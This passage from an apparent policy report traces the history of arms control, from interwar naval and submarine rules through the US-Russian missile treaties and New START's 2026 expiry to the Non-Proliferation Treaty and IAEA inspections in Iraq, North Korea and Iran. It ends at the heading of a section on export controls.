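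The Washington limits kept battleship fleets smaller for about 14 years, until Japan lawfully ended them. No change to the treaty's design could have satisfied the Japanese government, which had decided to dominate East Asia.

### Submarines and merchant crews

The 1930 treaty also contained a rule on submarine attacks against merchant ships, which governments repeated in a separate protocol in 1936 so that it would remain in force after the limits on ships expired. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats did not count as safe unless the weather was calm enough and land or another ship was near. The only exceptions were ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Germany accepted the rule in 1936.

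A cruiser could obey the rules on attacking merchant ships by stopping the ship and taking its crew aboard. But a submarine that surfaced gave up its main protection, and a single shell could sink it. It also had no room for fifty extra people and no spare sailors to take a captured ship to port. Scharre and Lamberth find that states held back at first but stopped doing so once war exposed these practical difficulties.

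On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning and killed more than 100 people. Hitler still wanted submarines to follow the rule, and the submarine's captain had disobeyed his orders. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, so each one served as a lookout for the navy. Germany then removed protection from one category of ship after another, and by the end of the year its submarine command had told crews not to rescue survivors. The United States had helped write the rule, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

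In September 1942 a German submarine sank the British liner Laconia, then surfaced to help the survivors, displayed a Red Cross flag and radioed its position. An American aircraft bombed it, and the German navy then forbade such rescues. After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the 1936 protocol, but it did not base his sentence on that violation, partly because Britain and the United States had fought in much the same way.

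### Bombing from the air

Governments tried several times between the wars to restrict bombing but never agreed on a binding treaty. In 1923 jurists from six countries drafted rules at The Hague that would have confined bombers to military targets and banned raids meant to terrorise civilians, but no government ratified them. At the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932–34, Britain wanted to keep bombing for policing remote parts of its empire. Delegates also worried that a country without bombers could quickly convert its airliners into them, an early case of a dual-use technology making a ban harder to agree on.

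When Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Polish cities anyway, but Britain and Germany mostly avoided bombing each other's cities for about eight months. After German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, Britain began to attack industry in the Ruhr. In August German crews bombed central London, probably by mistake. Britain replied with a raid on Berlin, and in September Germany began its long campaign against London.

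British bomber crews could not have kept to military targets even under strict orders. German fighters shot down too many bombers in daylight, so the Royal Air Force flew at night, when it could seldom find a factory. In August 1941 a British official compared crews' reports with photographs and found that only about a third of those who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Britain could either stop bombing Germany or choose targets as large as a city, and from February 1942 it aimed at cities.

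The same governments refrained from using gas on the battlefield throughout this war, so hatred of the enemy cannot fully explain why the rules on bombing and submarine warfare failed. The use of gas was obvious to anyone, but people under a bomb could not tell whether the crew had aimed at the docks. Governments also believed that bombers and submarines could win the war, which few believed of gas, so clearer rules might have broken down too.

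### Counting missiles

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an interim agreement that froze for five years the number of long-range missile launchers (silos on land and tubes on submarines). Satellites could count both, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. The agreement did not limit warheads, so the competition moved to them, as it had moved to cruisers in the 1920s. Both sides fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew.

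Later agreements lowered the ceilings and added inspectors. All the treaties in the table were between Washington and Moscow.

| Agreement | In force | What it limited | How each side checked | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–77 | Launchers for long-range missiles | National technical means | A freeze, while warheads increased |
| SALT II | Signed 1979, never in force | 2,400 launchers and bombers, later 2,250 | National technical means | Both sides broadly complied until 1986 |
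| INF | 1988–2019 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, with permanent monitors at one factory in each country | 2,692 missiles destroyed |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Inspections, exchanges of data, missile-test signals | From over 10,000 warheads each in 1990 to under 6,000 each in 2001 |
| SORT | 2003–11 | 1,700–2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 | No provisions of its own | New START replaced it before the deadline |
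| New START | 2011–26 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year, exchanges of data | 2011 to 2022: American warheads from 1,800 to 1,420, Russian from 1,537 to 1,549 |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had the most intrusive checks. American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. The Soviet Union was still allowed to make a long-range missile at Votkinsk whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so inspectors measured the containers that left the plant and could X-ray some of them. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

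The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) applied similar methods to long-range weapons. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) of 2002 set a much lower ceiling but contained no verification provisions, according to the Atlantic Council's *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?* (2026). SORT could work only because START I was still in force, so President Obama's officials hurried to replace START I before it expired in December 2009. Another treaty, START II, would have abolished land-based missiles with several warheads, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The United States and Russia signed it in 1993 but never implemented it, and Russia abandoned it in 2002.

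Under New START, inspectors at a missile base received a list of how many warheads each missile carried, chose one missile, and counted the objects on it, which were covered to hide their design. This balanced inspection against security in a practical way, because inspectors could check the number while learning little else. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead regardless of how many it could carry, so the true totals were higher than the official ones.

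Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit these agreements with dramatic cuts in both stockpiles since the Cold War. INF and START I deserve much of that credit, since both required the destruction of missiles or launchers under inspection. However, none of the treaties required either country to dismantle warheads, and in 1991 the two governments withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through parallel announcements rather than a treaty. New START has the weakest claim to credit for the cuts, because Russia was already below the treaty's limits on deployed warheads and on deployed missiles and bombers when it took effect. The treaty's main contribution was therefore to make both countries' forces predictable.

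### How the missile treaties ended

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Inspections had stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided, so the accusation rested on American intelligence. Russia later displayed the missile and claimed that its range was just under 500 kilometres. It also argued that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. American officials also complained that China could build as many of these missiles as it liked. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a formerly banned missile the same month. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

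New START broke down more slowly. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped sharing data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. The department's 2024 assessment was that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". Without inspectors, American intelligence could evidently rule out a large violation but not a small one.

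In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament six days later that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did.

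#### The argument over letting it lapse

Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when the United States faced several, RFE/RL reported. He also objected that New START left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends the decision not to extend the treaty, arguing that it contained only three numerical limits and left many Russian systems unrestricted.

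The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites an American estimate that China's nuclear stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to a little over 600 warheads, and will reach 1,000 by 2030. But Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* gives about 3,700 warheads for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. The case for dropping a limit on Russia therefore depends on how many warheads China will have in the 2030s. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that if Washington began to expand its arsenal, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could.

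The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could at most double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles, over several years, and could realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines over many months. It estimates that Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. With bomber weapons included, each country could nearly double its deployed force, though the Federation thinks such a maximum effort highly unlikely.

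#### Since February 2026

The Federation calls this the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic weapons, although strictly there was an earlier gap after the SALT interim agreement expired in 1977. The Senate never approved SALT II, yet both governments kept roughly to the limits until the United States deliberately exceeded them in 1986. Ceilings can therefore hold for years without a treaty in force. They are harder to trust now than then, because satellite images can be used to count silos but not the warheads inside a missile.

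Diplomacy has produced little since the expiry. Six months on, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and did not mention a treaty to reduce arms (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations, either with Washington alone or with China as well (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026).

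The three leaders also repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev first made that statement jointly in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping to prepare the INF Treaty. Five nuclear powers made it again in January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, and no treaty followed.

China is the main obstacle to a three-way limit. It says the United States and Russia must cut first, and it relies on secrecy to protect its smaller force from a surprise attack. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* describes a proposal that might require little of China, in which all three powers would promise to stay within New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis expects China to stay below that ceiling even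 if it fills all its launchers. If he is right, the limit wouldn't restrain China's present build-up, and the Council warns that the arrangement could become unstable without verification.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

Washington and Moscow still carry out several confidence-building measures from the Cold War. They notify each other of certain missile launches, for example, and run centres that can exchange messages at any hour. SIPRI concludes that the framework of strategic nuclear arms control has collapsed, which is true of the limits on weapons but not of these measures.

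The best-known measure of this kind is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which concerns warships. Researchers have since proposed similar rules for autonomous weapons. In the 1960s American and Soviet crews routinely harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past the carrier Essex. The two governments signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before the first SALT accords.

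The agreement regulated conduct at sea but did not limit ships, aircraft or weapons. It required captains to follow the international rules against collisions, keep out of the other side's formations, and signal their intentions when ships were close together. A ship shadowing another had to stay far enough away not to endanger it. The agreement barred crews from aiming guns, missiles or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, shining searchlights at their bridges or dropping objects in their path, and barred pilots from staging mock attacks on them. Each side had to warn mariners, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that might endanger shipping. A 1973 protocol extended some of this protection to merchant ships.

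Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused. The agreement largely did not cover submerged submarines, which continued to collide into the 1990s.

Complaints went through naval attachés. Once a year, officers from both navies met in private to review the incidents, often with photographs and film. Because the officers kept these meetings out of the press, they could admit a mistake without embarrassing their governments. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

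American accounts put serious incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the mid-1970s. The navies did not publish full records, and relations were already improving in 1972, so the fall does not prove that the agreement worked. American naval leaders still reported far fewer incidents in the early 1980s, when relations were very bad, which is stronger evidence. The agreement did not prevent every deliberate clash. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped the American cruiser Yorktown and destroyer Caron in waters off Crimea that Moscow regarded as its own.

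#### The Chinese versions

The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea but did not adopt detailed rules. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. In 2014 both countries joined a code of signals and safe conduct for Pacific navies and signed separate rules for encounters between their own ships. They added rules for aircraft in 2015. None of these rules is legally binding.

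The results have been poor. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer Decatur in the South China Sea. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole previous decade. China cancelled the safety talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the American House of Representatives visited Taiwan. They resumed in 2024.

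Legal status probably matters less here than the underlying dispute. The American and Soviet navies generally accepted each other's right to sail the high seas and wanted to avoid accidents. China objects to American surveillance off its coast at any distance, so a dangerous approach can serve its purpose by making the patrols riskier. The Yorktown collision came from a similar disagreement about where foreign warships could go.

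### What lasted, and why

The Incidents at Sea Agreement has outlived the Soviet Union and the INF Treaty. It was easy to keep, since neither navy gave up a weapon or gained anything from an accidental collision. It also contained no ratio that could become outdated. The Washington treaty tied Japan to 60 per cent of American strength, and it came under pressure when Japan outgrew that limit. The missile treaties were based on the assumption that only two arsenals mattered, and they came under pressure as China, which was not a party to them, built up its own.

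Inspections explain less of the difference in duration. The Washington limits lasted about 14 years with no inspections, while START I and New START each lasted 15 years with many. Inspectors made deeper and more detailed limits possible, such as those that required counting the warheads on a single missile. But they could not give either government a reason to renew the limits once it wanted more weapons or a different treaty.

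Rules of conduct do not necessarily last longer than limits on numbers. The submarine rule was a rule of conduct, and it began to fail on the day Britain entered the war. The Incidents at Sea Agreement covers how captains should behave near a rival they are not fighting. The two navies have never gone to war with each other, so nobody knows how much of that caution would last once fighting began.

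## Case history of nuclear weapons

The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, governments first tried to settle the separate question of whether other states could have them. If rules are easier to agree on early, this attempt should have had the best chance of success.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by a group of American officials and scientists, concluded that inspectors alone could not police national nuclear programmes, because the same plants could make material for power stations or bombs. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, leaving only safer work to national governments. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant, which would warn everyone else.

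Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb, destroy existing ones within three months and agree on controls afterwards. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and the talks ended without an agreement.

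Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb project and admit foreigners to its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs. American planners had poor maps of Soviet industry, so inspections to verify compliance would also have shown them where to aim, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union, a very closed country, was complying.

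Better terms might not have persuaded Stalin, who had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and whose spies had already obtained American designs. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The American monopoly may even have made agreement harder. Under the plan, the United States would have given up its weapons but kept its scientists' knowledge, leaving every rival permanently behind.

### The bargain of 1968

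Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb, and the United States feared that more nuclear states would mean more wars it could not control. The two governments therefore worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

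The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, although France and China did not join until 1992. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and all members promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

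These promises differ greatly in precision. A state without the bomb has an immediate duty that inspectors can check, while Article VI sets no date, warhead numbers or inspections for disarmament. India objected to this inequality and never joined. But neither superpower would have signed a treaty that required it to give up the weapons on which it based its defence. Most other governments had no bomb programme to give up, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours would not start one.

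The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave the states without nuclear weapons some bargaining power. They could have threatened to let it lapse unless the five recognized nuclear-weapon states disarmed faster. In 1995 members extended it indefinitely in exchange for political commitments that nobody could enforce.

### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A state without nuclear weapons gives the agency a list of all its nuclear material and the designs of the plants that handle it. Each plant keeps accounts much as a warehouse does. Inspectors audit the books, count and weigh items, measure their radiation and take samples for analysis. The central calculation is

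material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the month with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and ends with 108, two kilograms are unaccounted for. Either somebody took them or the measurements were slightly wrong. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

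Accounting works less well in large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras where material could leave the building. Inspectors cannot stop a government from taking the material, so they try to raise the alarm early enough for other governments to act. For this reason, the agency aims to detect the loss of material ready for weapons use within about a month.

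Many states accept nuclear inspections partly because, as Vaynman and Volpe argue, inspectors learn little about a country's other forces. But the five nuclear-weapon states admit inspectors only to facilities they volunteer, and most of the world's bomb material is not monitored. SIPRI reports that monitoring covers about 10 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 160 of its 565 tonnes of separated plutonium.

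### India's test and the suppliers

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. India called the test a peaceful explosion. The test did not violate the NPT because India had not joined the treaty.

The main exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines, published in 1978, allowed sales of listed equipment only if the buyer accepted safeguards and promised not to build nuclear explosives. In 1992 the group began requiring most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, including those that used no imported equipment.

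Pakistan showed how a determined buyer could get around these controls. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch enrichment firm in the 1970s, and Pakistan bought many of the parts separately from European companies. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The suppliers also made a large exception themselves in 2008, when American pressure led them to waive the full-safeguards requirement for India, whose nuclear test had prompted them to form the group.

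### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor there that it feared would produce plutonium. Iraq then put far more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered enrichment work on a huge scale. Some of it was at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that earlier inspectors had never entered.

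The old safeguards had worked as designed, but they concentrated on material that a state had declared. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to deal with undeclared material. A state that accepts it also reports on uranium mining, research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces and test the samples for microscopic traces of uranium.

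More than 140 states now apply the protocol, but it is voluntary. States with the most to hide can avoid it, though refusing may attract suspicion. Libya and Syria did not have it in force when they pursued secret projects. American and British intelligence exposed Libya's purchases in 2003, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 before inspectors knew about it.

#### Iraq before the invasion of 2003

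Iraq obstructed the inspectors throughout the 1990s. In September 1991 its guards held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop it from leaving with documents about the bomb programme. Iraq ended cooperation in 1998, and the inspectors left shortly before American and British air strikes that December. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services, partly confirming Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies.

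Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. After years of Iraqi lies, the American government would not accept this finding, and the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks after the report. American investigators then concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator that he had resisted inspections partly because he did not want Iran to see how weak Iraq was.

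### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction, and the country joined the NPT in 1991. He told the public about the weapons in 1993. Inspectors compared years of production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

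The Non-Proliferation Treaty had little to do with South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons, because the country joined after dismantling them. When it made the decision, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat had faded, and the white government was preparing to share or lose power. But membership gave South Africa a way to prove that it had dismantled the bombs, and helped end its isolation.

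Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons, which they had inherited from the Soviet Union, and all had joined the NPT by 1994. Russia, Britain and the United States promised that year to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so a government considering giving up its nuclear weapons today has reason to doubt such promises.

### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. Their samples soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002, when American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled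 the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

The safeguards worked in North Korea, where inspectors detected a discrepancy in the country's plutonium declaration 14 years before its first nuclear test. But governments did not agree on a response that would stop the programme. The United States considered bombing the reactor in 1994 but feared a war that could destroy Seoul, and China did not want North Korea to collapse. The case also exposed a weakness in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a member acquire nuclear technology for civilian use and then leave with three months' notice.

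### Iran after two wars

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed with six powers in 2015 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235 and to accept unusually close monitoring. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

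The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* cites the IAEA's estimate that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, this stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. Iran would need to enrich it to about 90 per cent to reach weapons grade.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The Iranian news site Tabnak has published what it presents as the text of a later IAEA report, which describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.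 The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared them void on 20 November. The agreement had produced some results before then. The IAEA (2025) told its board on 19 November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear facilities. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September, but they have had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In a report on 13 November, the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, though this is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remain at one site, but it cannot check. JNS's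 *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran first mentioned shortly before the 2025 war.

At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). His objection has some merit, because inspectors would establish which equipment and uranium had survived and an attacker would want the same information, though it is also convenient for a government with something to hide. The bombing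 has made the trade-off between transparency and security much worse for Iran.

In September 2026 the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) recounts that the board had put off the referral three times since finding non-compliance. New sanctions would need nine votes in the Council and no veto, and Russia and China had both voted against the referral. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calling the referral "an exercise in futility". Older UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025 through a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal that allowed no veto, although Russia and China reject their legality.

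The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants, which must have slowed any attempt to make large amounts of bomb material. But SIPRI judges that the strikes undermined their stated purpose because they ended continuous monitoring. It is too early to know which effect will matter more. Iraq's response to the 1981 bombing is a discouraging precedent, though Iraq had less to rebuild and was monitored less closely.

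### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Members last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

The immediate dispute was over a sentence in the draft that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it, according to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and never put the text to the members.

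The five nuclear-weapon states agreed on little else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was dropped between the first draft and the last, including criticism of growing arsenals, a successor to New START, human control over nuclear weapons, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus to this resistance as well as the Iran war. The record supports that view, since settling the sentence on Iran would still have left members with a weak document.

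The treaty's obligations remain in force even when a conference fails, so failed conferences are a poor measure of whether states comply. They are better evidence that states without nuclear weapons have run out of ways to make the five nuclear-weapon states disarm. The next conference will meet in 2031.

### Nine possessors instead of 25

SIPRI estimates that nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement.

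| State | First test | Position under the NPT | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | Nuclear-weapon state | 5,420 |
| Britain | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state | 225 |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state | 370 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state | 620 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | 170 |
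| North Korea | 2006 | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | 60 |
| Israel | None confirmed | Never joined | 90 |

Israel probably had its first weapons by 1967, so the number of nuclear-armed states has risen only from six to nine since the treaty opened for signature. Nine is far below Kennedy's figures, but he was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and he was trying to win support for a ban on nuclear tests. The difference between his warning and the present total is therefore not a measure of what the treaty achieved.

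**Alliances.** West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia could all have built a bomb, and their restraint is hard to explain without American protection. But an alliance was not always enough, because Britain and France built their own weapons as NATO members. SIPRI now describes American promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons as losing credibility, which will test how much of the four countries' restraint came from the treaty.

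The superpowers also pressured other states to give up weapons work. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea cancel the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, and in 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a reactor after an informer revealed secret weapons work. Both had signed the NPT and depended on the United States for their security. Washington was more lenient when it had other priorities. It stopped pressing Israel in 1969, and in the 1980s it tolerated Pakistan's programme because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

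Cost and scarce materials slowed every nuclear programme. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and plutonium has to be made in a reactor. The United States spent most of its wartime bomb budget on plants to produce the two materials, not on designing the weapons. Controls on a few bottlenecks can therefore delay a nuclear programme, but they could not delay the spread of small drones in the same way. Scarcity explains delays better than it explains why rich countries held back. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium and has no bomb, while Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite being poor. SIPRI notes that any state with a civilian nuclear industry can produce fissile material.

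Some governments decided they did not need nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry around 1990 and began inspecting each other's facilities, several years before either joined the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted nuclear weapons and did not join the treaty. This strongly suggests a selection effect, in which the states that joined tended to be those that already did not want the weapons. Researchers have also tried to measure this effect statistically.

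The treaty probably still made a difference, because the other causes partly depended on it. American officials could ask South Korea to keep a promise instead of demanding a favour. The treaty gave exporters a standard for deciding which customers to refuse, and its inspections reassured neighbours who might otherwise have started programmes of their own. North Korea is the only state known to have built a bomb after joining as a state without nuclear weapons, although Iraq, Libya and Syria also tried.

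### Use, stocks, spread and duration

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The NPT does not forbid use, so better explanations are fear of retaliation and a growing sense that the bomb is unlike other weapons. The United States also refrained in Vietnam, against an enemy without nuclear weapons, which suggests that fear of retaliation is not the whole explanation, although North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies. By limiting how many states have the bomb, the treaty may also have reduced the number of crises in which a government could consider using it.

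Global stocks of nuclear warheads have fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, almost entirely because of decisions and agreements made by Washington and Moscow. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave other governments a basis for complaint but no way to force reductions. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. SIPRI expects that states will soon add warheads faster than they dismantle them.

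The regime's main achievement was slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the effects of alliances, pressure and cost. Only four states built their first bomb after 1968, and one of them, South Africa, later gave up its weapons. The regime worked best with states that could build a bomb but had no overwhelming reason to, and it had much less influence over governments that believed their survival depended on one.

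The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) counts 191 parties, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Inspections have been less durable than membership. Iran still belongs to the treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency has been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium since June 2025.

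## Case histories of export controls on missiles, drones and hacking software

Export controls restrict sellers and don't require the buyer's consent, so they can affect governments that would refuse any treaty. But a government that wants an armed drone can still turn to a seller outside the agreement. Missiles are easier to make than the nuclear bomb material that concerns the Nuclear Suppliers Group, small drones are easier still, and hacking software can be emailed across a border.

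### How a supplier club works

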